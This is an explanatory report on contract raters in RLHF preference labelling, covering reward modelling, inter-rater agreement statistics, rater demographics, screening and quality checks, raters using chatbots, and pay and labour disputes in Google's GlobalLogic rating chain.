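# Short-term contract raters in preference labelling: who they are, how they judge responses and how reliable their judgements are

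## What do preference raters do, and how is their reliability measured?

Preference labelling is paid work in which people read a language model's responses and record which are better. AI companies use these records to train the model further, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that moves a model towards responses people are likely to prefer. Raters are also called labelers, annotators, evaluators or AI trainers in job adverts and research papers. Most are contract raters. A vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for AI companies) takes them on for one project or a limited period, and they are not permanent employees of the AI company.

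*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed public account of the work, describing how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Much of current practice is private. In the 2026 edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts collecting preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

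### From prompt to trained model

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the book, illustrates the process with a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" but gives no explanation beyond physics. The two responses in a comparison usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because the model learns more from comparisons of its own typical output than from comparisons of another model's.

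A rater reads two responses and marks a preference on a scale. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points and no tie, so every rater had to favour one response. The InstructGPT raters instead ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so ranking produces many comparisons for little work, but pairs from one ranking are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

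When our rater picks A, the preference label that enters the dataset normally has three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It usually leaves out how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. Meta did use preference strength in training Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap in score where the preference was strong, but removed this from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the label also omits the rater's reasons, so training has to infer them from patterns across many similar pairs. The chosen response may still be wrong, because when both responses are wrong the rater picks the less bad one.

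The labels go to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and response. The link between those numbers and the rater's choice is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. Suppose that before training the reward model gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives a 45% chance that a rater picks A. The rater did pick A, so training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. It does this by minimising the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is 0.80 before the adjustment. If A's score were 1 higher than B's, the probability would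 be 73% and the loss would be 0.31.

Only the difference between scores affects the predictions. Adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged, and a single score, such as 2.4, is not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns in particular against reading it as the chance that a response is right. The reward model predicts which response raters will prefer, and it does so imperfectly. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of raters held out of training.

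In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward model. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the InstructGPT reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for this stage. The judgement about the blue sky therefore affects answers to questions that no rater saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula and so makes the same assumptions about raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys this method and many related ones.

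### What the formula assumes about raters

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. According to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), it was originally meant to rank competitors in sports, where it is natural to suppose that each player has some underlying strength and that the stronger player usually wins. When the model is applied to preference labelling, responses take the place of players, and a rater's choice between two responses takes the place of a match result.

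*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula used to model raters' choices: one number captures everything that matters about a response, only the difference between two such numbers affects the choice, preferences are never circular, and each comparison is independent of the others and unaffected by who made it. The formula therefore treats raters as interchangeable, with the same fixed taste and choices that vary at random, more so when the two responses' numbers are close.

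Real raters depart from this in two ways. First, a rater's preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, a rater may choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for brevity and C over A for tone. Second, raters differ from each other. If half of them always want the longer answer and half always want the shorter, the best-fitting score gap between a long and a short response is zero, just as it would be if every rater were indifferent and tossed a coin. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of rater who made them; rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Standard training does not attempt to separate these types, since it discards the rater's identity before fitting. *PEBS* (2026) describes the result as a reward model of an average rater who corresponds to no individual.

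None of this makes the formula useless. Lambert calls it an approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use. Under the formula, though, raters sometimes disagree even when they are careful and have the same tastes. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, a rater picks A 73% of the time. Two raters choosing independently at that rate will both pick A in 53% of cases and both pick B in 7%, so they agree only about 61% of the time.

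### The tasks raters do in 2026

The classic task is to compare two responses. This is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either, and because comparing responses is more sensitive to small differences than scoring one alone. Raters can also score a single response. InstructGPT's raters scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, invented facts, gave harmful advice and so on. A company can turn scores into preference pairs by matching a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that in practice almost everyone who trains on preferences uses pairwise rankings and keeps the scores as extra information.

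Much of the newer work involves written criteria, or rubrics. *You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026), describes two projects that Katya, a former content marketer, worked on for the vendor Mercor. On one, several hundred people made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. On the other, Katya judged chatbots' conversations with real users against set criteria, such as how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

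The feature attributes the demand for criteria to AI's success at programming. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals to write tests that come close. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* presents this as a promotion for the worker, from preference labeler to architect of the evaluation. Scale AI is a vendor and has an interest in that description, but the work has changed. Once the criteria exist, people often leave the process. Snorkel AI, another vendor, notes that training may involve thousands of evaluated steps, too many for human raters, so an LLM judge (a language model that scores responses in a person's place) applies the rubric and usually reduces the result to one number. A badly written criterion affects every response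 that the judge scores with it, while a careless comparison affects only one pair.

Rubrics may not produce better judgements than plain comparison, despite their popularity. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess model-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality, alternating between the two methods from task to task. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, they preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. The higher-quality piece came out ahead only 54.2% of the time when they scored the work against an expert-written rubric, counting ties as half, and chance would give 50%. Direct comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring. Rubric scoring did worse partly because two pieces of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion in about three quarters of cases.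 The study covers only one set of rubrics in one profession, and rubrics also record why a response scored as it did, which is useful in itself.

Comparing responses is probably still one of several tasks that contract raters do, but its share of their work is not publicly known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as still common because it is simple and fits the mathematics. Lambert adds that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models, and that human effort now goes largely into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Users now make some of the comparisons that paid raters used to make, in products that show them two answers and ask them to choose one. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* counted 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026 and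 sorted them into 12 kinds of work, including AI evaluation, data annotation and writing, but no category covers only the comparison of two responses.

### Reliability is not correctness

A judgement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone makes it again, and valid if it is right. Reliable judgements are not always valid. Two raters who always choose the longer response will agree perfectly and make the same choices next month, whatever the responses contain. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker pieces of legal work to reverse which piece in each pair was longer, then asked returning lawyers to compare them again. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. That need not be an error, since thorough legal work tends to be long, but agreement among the lawyers could not show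 whether it was.

Testing validity requires an answer that doesn't come from the raters' judgements. Sums and pieces of code have one. For many other tasks, vendors rely on gold items, which are test items with answers fixed in advance, mixed into the ordinary work. Scale AI reports in a guide to these statistics that experts rate its gold items. When raters choose the better of two poems, there may be no right answer, in which case only reliability can be measured.

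Reliability covers two things. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Intra-rater consistency is how often one rater gives the same judgement when shown the item again, perhaps with the two responses in swapped positions. Low agreement can arise because raters hold different standards or because they make mistakes. For example, two raters who agree on 73% of pairs might each be perfectly consistent but hold standards that conflict on the other 27%. Or they might share one standard and each make mistakes, independently and at random, on about 16% of pairs. Only a repeat test can distinguish these cases. Raters with different but steady standards would match their own earlier answers every time, while raters who make random mistakes at this rate would match them 73% of the time. Clearer instructions may help when standards conflict, and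 rest, practice or a second opinion may help when raters make mistakes.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same judgement, divided by the number they both judged. If they judge 200 pairs of responses and pick the same response in 146, their agreement is 73%, close to the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported among their training raters. The figure is easy to understand, but it overstates reliability because two raters who tossed coins would agree on about 100 of the pairs.

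Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater picks each response. If both raters pick response A in half of the pairs, the probability that both pick A by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that both pick B is also 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. With an observed agreement of 0.73, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

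If both raters instead pick A in 80% of the pairs and still agree on 146, chance agreement becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16. Kappa is lower because each rater picks B 40 times, but they pick it together in only 13 pairs, compared with the 8 expected by chance. On a widely used scale from 1977, a kappa of 0.46 is "moderate" agreement and 0.16 is "slight".

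Whether the lower figure is fair depends on where the 80% came from. If software randomly decides which response appears as A, raters have no good reason to pick A so often and are probably favouring a position on the screen, so a low kappa is appropriate. But if A always holds the output of a newer and better model, the raters may be correctly agreeing that its responses are better, in which case the low kappa is unfair. Statisticians have proposed other corrections for such cases. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, regardless of how often raters choose each one. Gwet's AC1 lowers the estimate of chance agreement when one option dominates, on the theory that most of the items were then easy to judge.

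Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgements, which makes it practical for a labelling project where hundreds of people each see a different part of the data. With two raters and no missing judgements, it barely differs from kappa.

| 200 pairs, agreement on 146 | Each rater picks A 50% of the time | Each rater picks A 80% of the time |
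|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Brennan–Prediger coefficient | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

According to Scale AI's guide, Google has used Krippendorff's alpha to assess datasets, and Meta has used a version of Gwet's coefficient to assess models. As the right-hand column shows, a reader comparing two such figures could mistake a difference in formula for a difference between raters.

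### Ties and longer scales

The form of the question also changes the figure. Suppose the two raters use a four-point scale, on which each response can be slightly or much better, and choose the four points equally often. They haven't changed their minds about which response is better, so they still favour the same one in 146 of the 200 pairs. But they choose exactly the same point in only 90 of those 146, because in the other 56 one rater chooses "much" and the other "slightly". Exact agreement drops to 45%, chance agreement drops to 25%, and kappa is 0.27.

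Weighted kappa addresses this by giving partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a four-point scale, judgements one step apart get two thirds of full credit, those two steps apart get one third, and those at opposite ends get none. If all 54 of the remaining disagreements were between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", weighted kappa would be 0.56. The same judgements would then give a kappa of 0.27, 0.46 or 0.56, depending on whether the analyst requires an exact match, looks only at direction or allows for distance. Since most training uses only direction, the figure for direction is usually the most relevant to the reward model.

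A tie option can raise or lower agreement between raters. If 30 of the 54 disputed pairs in the balanced two-choice case were so close that both raters would have called them even, adding a tie button would raise agreement to 88% and kappa to 0.81. If instead each rater used the button on 20 pairs where the other did not, and they had previously agreed on all 40, agreement would fall to 53% and kappa to 0.20. Some analysts drop every pair that either rater called a tie. In the second case, that would leave 160 pairs, with agreement on 106 of them, or 66%.

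## Who are the raters, and how are they chosen and trained?

Most public knowledge of preference raters comes from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between 2020 and 2022, when a few dozen people could supply most of the labels for a model. Vendors now recruit thousands of raters, many of them professionals who judge responses in their own field. AI companies publish much less about these newer raters than they did about the early groups.

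### Four documented groups

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained an OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts. They recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. OpenAI used Upwork and Scale AI again to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Anthropic began with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added Upwork. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, invited US Mechanical Turk workers with "master" status, which marks a good record on the site.

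The largest of the four groups worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia released for anyone to use. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated supplied those for questions in languages other than English (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In the table below, the age and education figures for Anthropic's raters come from the summary of the company's paper in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025).

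| Group | Number of raters | Nationality or location | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2020) | 21 answered a survey | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 67% under 40 | About 85% had a degree |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | About 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 74% under 35 | 89% had a degree |
| Anthropic, chat assistant (2022) | About 20 produced 80% of the early data | All in the US | About 80% aged 45 or under | Over 70% had a degree |
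| Nvidia, HelpSteer3 (2025) | Over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | Not published | Relevant degree required for science questions |

The OpenAI surveys had so few respondents that one person moves a percentage by about five points. The apparent fall in the American share, from 45% to 17%, is the difference between roughly nine people and three. Both surveys were voluntary, and about half of the InstructGPT raters did not answer. Of those who did, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which Chalkidis reports as the share of raters in Southeast Asia. Only 22%, all Filipino, had a Southeast Asian nationality. The published results list no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

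The number of raters also doesn't show how evenly the work was divided. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related Anthropic project in which 324 US workers tried to provoke harmful responses from a model, and about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. The split was similarly uneven among the Anthropic raters in the table. A reward model trained on such data learns mostly from the most prolific raters, however varied the rest of the group may be.

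The early groups were young and well educated. In the red-teaming project, 66% of workers had at least a college degree, twice the share in the US population. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chatbot, reported that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its raters and acknowledged that the raters might not resemble the chatbot's users.

HelpSteer3 drew raters from a much wider set of countries, 77 in all, but mainly for programming and multilingual questions. For general questions in English, 57% of raters were in the US, 17% in the UK and 11% in Canada, about 85% in total, and the split for science was almost the same. For programming, the US share fell to 25%, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. For multilingual questions, China was the largest source of raters, at 13%.

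The amount of work per person differed even more than the location. Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 comparison, or roughly 20 to 30 judgements per rater on the comparisons that Nvidia kept. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons. If 20 people produced 80% of those as well, they averaged more than 6,000 each. Raters who make thousands of comparisons get plenty of practice, but their tastes dominate the data, while a rater who makes 25 has little influence and hardly any time to learn the job.

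### The professionals recruited since 2025

HelpSteer3 had entry requirements that the early projects lacked. Raters of science questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language they rated. Wang and colleagues argued that harder questions call for specialists. They also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though these companies had the strongest models and could have used them for labelling instead.

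Vendors have since built much of their business on such people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 find workers, including coders, legal experts, investment bankers, media producers and journalists, for companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

According to Bianet, some people take up this work because they have lost corporate jobs or fear losing them. Others are writers and artists without enough paid work, or recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a poor job market. Still others have full-time jobs and do the work in the evenings for extra income. Advertised rates of up to $150 an hour are an obvious attraction. The article gives no figures for the size of each group, which would matter because a lawyer with a full-time practice can probably leave a badly run project more easily than one who has just lost a job.

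The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day. This is the best recent indication of how many raters there are, but the count appears to include everyone on Mercor's projects, not only those who compare responses. Adding up the totals that different vendors advertise would not give a better figure, because one person can register with several vendors.

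That article's headline refers to an unusual feature of the work, which is that professionals are teaching AI models to do the jobs they themselves trained for. This could make them judge more or less carefully, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### What companies disclose now

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis graded each set of documents on ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). The early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had good documentation, but later versions had much less or none.

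OpenAI's later documents, through to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, add nothing to the InstructGPT paper's account of who the raters are. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 and described some of the tests it gave candidates, but did not publish the number of raters or their backgrounds. For Llama 4 it mentions only "human-generated data from our vendors". Google says in its first Gemini report that it considers diversity of age, ethnicity and gender presentation for certain data projects, but does not specify whether preference labelling is one of them. Chalkidis found no information on the hiring of raters for Gemma or Qwen.

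Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 give slightly more detail. They state that several "data work platforms" hire and manage workers who choose between model responses, evaluate responses against a range of criteria and test models for safety problems. The Claude 4 document shows that people were still doing this work in May 2025. The documents do not give the number of raters, their countries or how the platforms choose them.

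Developers may say little about their raters because data is a competitive asset, and vendor names and screening test designs would help a rival. Chalkidis adds that technical reports now focus on new abilities such as reasoning and tool use, that there may be little new to say about human feedback, and that AI-generated feedback has replaced much of it. Chalkidis also sees a more troubling effect, "labor obfuscation", in which the documents make people's contribution seem smaller than it was.

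A company that uses fewer raters would write less about them, so a short paragraph in a system card is weak evidence that the company is hiding something. But the vendors have grown, so the human work has probably not disappeared. The most detailed recent description of raters comes from HelpSteer3, an open dataset, and nobody outside the companies can tell how closely those raters resemble the people who label data for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

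### How OpenAI trained its summary raters

The early papers still give the fullest public account of how a project trains new raters. Stiennon and colleagues designed their process to fix a problem in earlier work on training models from human feedback, where raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. They therefore defined a good summary as one that they themselves would judge to be good. They used raters because they did not have time to make tens of thousands of comparisons.

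The process became stricter as the project went on, but it generally ran as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
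3. The team kept raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.
4. Those raters worked through large batches. Most comparisons went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The team used the shared questions as a crude measure of quality and showed raters the cases on which they had disagreed.
5. The researchers occasionally did the task again themselves, to see how often each rater's choices matched theirs. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

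Raters could ask questions and debate difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual raters on video calls. Raters learned much of the standard for judging summaries through these discussions, because the written instructions could not settle every case. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with a note that there were no firm rules for trading one against another and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

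The team also checked for two problems that simple agreement would miss. The first was that people use confidence scales differently. Raters answered on a nine-point scale, and for each rater the team found the confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time. It used only labels above that level when it compared reward models. The second problem was drift, a gradual change in the standard that raters apply. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model's summaries and summaries written by Reddit users. A change in how often raters as a group preferred one source would probably have meant that their standard had moved, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

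This process is good at producing raters who judge as the researchers do. It cannot correct a mistake that the researchers share, and their feedback to raters may spread it. There is less evidence than one might expect for the final step, dismissing the weakest raters. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model without the labels of raters who agreed less often with the researchers, the model did not improve. The result suggests that once a project has removed the clearly unsuitable raters, ranking the rest by agreement is of limited use. It does not show that dismissal was pointless, because the worst raters had already left and removing labels also left less data to learn from.

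### A screening test at OpenAI, and none at Anthropic

The prompts given to InstructGPT's raters covered much more than summarising Reddit posts, and some were sexual, violent or political. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful material, so they gave candidates a four-part test. Candidates first flagged prompts and responses that might cause strong negative feelings, then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Next, candidates wrote their own responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these responses from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

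OpenAI asked the last question because it wanted a team that could recognise offensive content about many groups, but the law did not allow it to choose contractors by demographic criteria. The cut-offs were flexible, at about 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. A 75% bar is demanding for a matter of taste, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time in the summary project.

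Selected raters went through an onboarding process and received detailed instructions and access to another shared chat room. All 19 raters who answered the survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, although satisfied raters may have been more likely to reply. The researchers kept revising the instructions to fix passages that confused people. They also changed the order of priorities, asking raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

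OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with each other slightly more, so screening made little visible difference to overall preferences. But the test was mainly meant to identify people who notice harmful content, and because the prompts were mostly harmless, this comparison would barely measure that skill.

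Bai and colleagues took almost the opposite approach, choosing raters by the quality of their conversations with the model rather than by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They read samples from the most prolific workers, on the theory that people who write well and raise interesting subjects would also be better judges of responses. Those who did well joined a "select" group, with a Slack channel where they could report problems. Anthropic banned a small number of workers whose data was very poor.

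Raters on this project mostly applied their own ideas of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers hoped that using varied raters and averaging many independent opinions would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They later found that their own choices matched the raters' only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Raters also often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. They could have caught this error by clicking the links, but the researchers had not expected them to check many facts.

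The difference in agreement rates is not good evidence that OpenAI's stricter method worked better. Two people have more to disagree about in an open-ended conversation than in a short summary, and OpenAI had selected raters for agreeing with its researchers, which raises agreement almost by definition. Bai and colleagues' theory about good writers is plausible but unproven, because they never compared the labels of raters who wrote well with those of raters who wrote badly.

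Later projects have mostly become more selective. Meta tested candidates for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and had them answer questions on sensitive topics, grade responses and write their own. According to Chalkidis, these tests were for people who wrote example responses, and it is unclear whether preference raters took them. Raters for the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before joining.

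The vendor's training may also influence the judgements. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI tended to call one response "better", while raters from Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the responses Translated's raters saw may really have been closer in quality, because the multilingual prompts were older and probably easier. The two groups didn't rate the same comparisons, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

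### Checks during the work

Once raters have started, projects use several kinds of check, which catch different problems. The simplest is an attention check, such as an instruction hidden in the task to choose the response on the left, or a pair in which one response is nonsense. A rater who fails is probably not reading the text, but passing proves little because it requires only reading.

A project can keep a running score of each rater's answers to gold items, which are comparisons it already has answers for, and retrain or remove raters who fall below a pass mark. If the mark is 16 correct out of 20, a rater who guesses at random between two responses has a 0.6% chance of passing. A rater who matches the gold answer 75% of the time has a 41% chance, and one who matches it 85% of the time has an 83% chance. A short test therefore rejects almost all guessers, but it also passes many mediocre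 raters and rejects about one in six of the good ones. Longer tests separate mediocre raters from good ones better, but the project has to pay for more answers that it already has.

Gold items are also hard to choose. A careful rater may reasonably disagree with the fixed answer when the two responses are close in quality, so projects that want a fair test will favour items where one response is obviously worse. Because almost everyone gets these right, the score mostly measures attention. It gives little information about the close comparisons on which raters are most likely to differ.

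In its summary project, OpenAI gives raters some of the same questions and looks for people who are often in the minority, which avoids the need for a fixed answer. However, raters can be in the minority because they are careless, have unusual taste or know more than the others. A chemist who spots an error that four other people missed would look like a poor rater on that item.

Some projects add a tier of reviewers, who read a sample of the work and approve, correct or reject it. Meta used what it called highly skilled content managers for this on Llama 2, although again they seem to have reviewed example responses and not comparisons. Reviewers can tell when a rater has misunderstood an instruction, which a score alone would not show. But they usually see the rater's answer before forming their own view, so their approval is weaker evidence than a second, independent judgement.

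In HelpSteer3, raters independently scored each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote one or two sentences of explanation. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest together. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison. Otherwise they averaged the three scores and rounded the result.

Suppose five raters give scores of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, and the final label is −2, meaning the first response is better. The two raters who preferred the second response have no effect on the label, whether they were careless or valued something the others did not. The high agreement reported for HelpSteer3 was therefore measured after the filter had removed much of the disagreement.

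### Raters who use language models

All of these checks can miss a rater who pastes both responses into a chatbot and submits its choice. This saves the rater time, and a good chatbot will pass attention checks and most gold items. HelpSteer3's guidelines allowed raters to check facts with a search engine but prohibited language models. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI and Translated took several measures to enforce the ban, but they don't say what the measures were or how many raters were caught.

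The best-known estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from a different kind of task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on software trained to recognise machine-written summaries and on keystroke records that showed whether text had been typed or pasted. In a follow-up experiment, the estimate was around 30% when workers received no instruction about using models. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made doing so less convenient, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

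Those figures do not transfer directly to preference labelling. Writing a summary takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of effort, but choosing between two short responses may take less time than pasting them into another window. Raters are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when the responses are long and technical. The models have also improved greatly since 2023, and far more people use them every day. The rate among today's raters could be well above or below one third.

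Chatbot use would also be harder to measure in preference labels than in written summaries, because software can examine a summary's wording, while a click on "A is better" looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice. This is one argument for asking raters to explain their choices in writing, as HelpSteer3 did. Reviewers can then inspect the explanations, although a rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict can also ask it for a reason.

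When raters use a chatbot to choose between responses, the harm depends on what the company wanted. If the chatbot's choice is more accurate than the rater's would have been, the label improves. But the company has paid for a human opinion and received a chatbot's, which it could have generated itself for much less. It may also import the chatbot's preferences without knowing. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. There is also a legal risk, because OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of labels that its models produce. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will tend to agree with each other, which would look like an improvement on a project's quality dashboard.

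## On what terms do raters work?

A rater who fails too many gold items, works too slowly or uses a chatbot despite a ban can lose access to the work without notice. Whether the rater is entitled to an explanation, or to pay for hours already worked, depends largely on who employs them and on their legal status. Many raters have no formal employer, and others have one that may be two or three contracts removed from the company whose model they judge.

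### From Google to the rater

Google buys rating work for its Gemini models from GlobalLogic, a services firm owned by the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, including Cynet and Digitive. That count comes from confidential union records cited in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. A rater who judges a Google model's answers may therefore have a contract with Digitive and work on a GlobalLogic project.

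GlobalLogic had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search engine, and in 2023 it added "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The size of this workforce isn't public, but a person who works with the GlobalLogic raters estimated that there are up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). Outside staff became the majority of the global workforce at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018 (Fortune, 2025).

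AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic may use several staffing firms to make them bid against each other on labour costs, but they offer no direct evidence of this motive. Workers put the pay of GlobalLogic's own raters at roughly $28–32 an hour and that of agency raters at $18–22, according to Particle News's summary of a September 2025 WIRED report. Part of the gap could reflect experience or different duties.

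The chain also makes it hard to say who is responsible for a rater's conditions. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that when raters complained in 2025, Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were therefore responsible for "the employment and working conditions of their employees". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google's answer may be legally right, but a client can still influence the working conditions of people it doesn't employ. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of all rating projects for Google had warned raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the project was not yet secure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want large technology companies to share legal responsibility with their subcontractors and to take part in union negotiations.

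Raters who tried to change these terms say GlobalLogic punished them. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions in early 2025. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on workers' online "social spaces", and a complaint that February alleged that the company was illegally silencing talk about pay. By Levario's account, GlobalLogic later fired him for continuing to use those spaces, days after he filed a whistleblower complaint. Two more workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes. GlobalLogic also dismissed more than 200 raters over about two months in 2025. The complaints alone don't establish why these raters lost their jobs. Retaliation would explain the timing, but vendors also cut staff for ordinary commercial reasons.

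### Employee, temp or independent contractor

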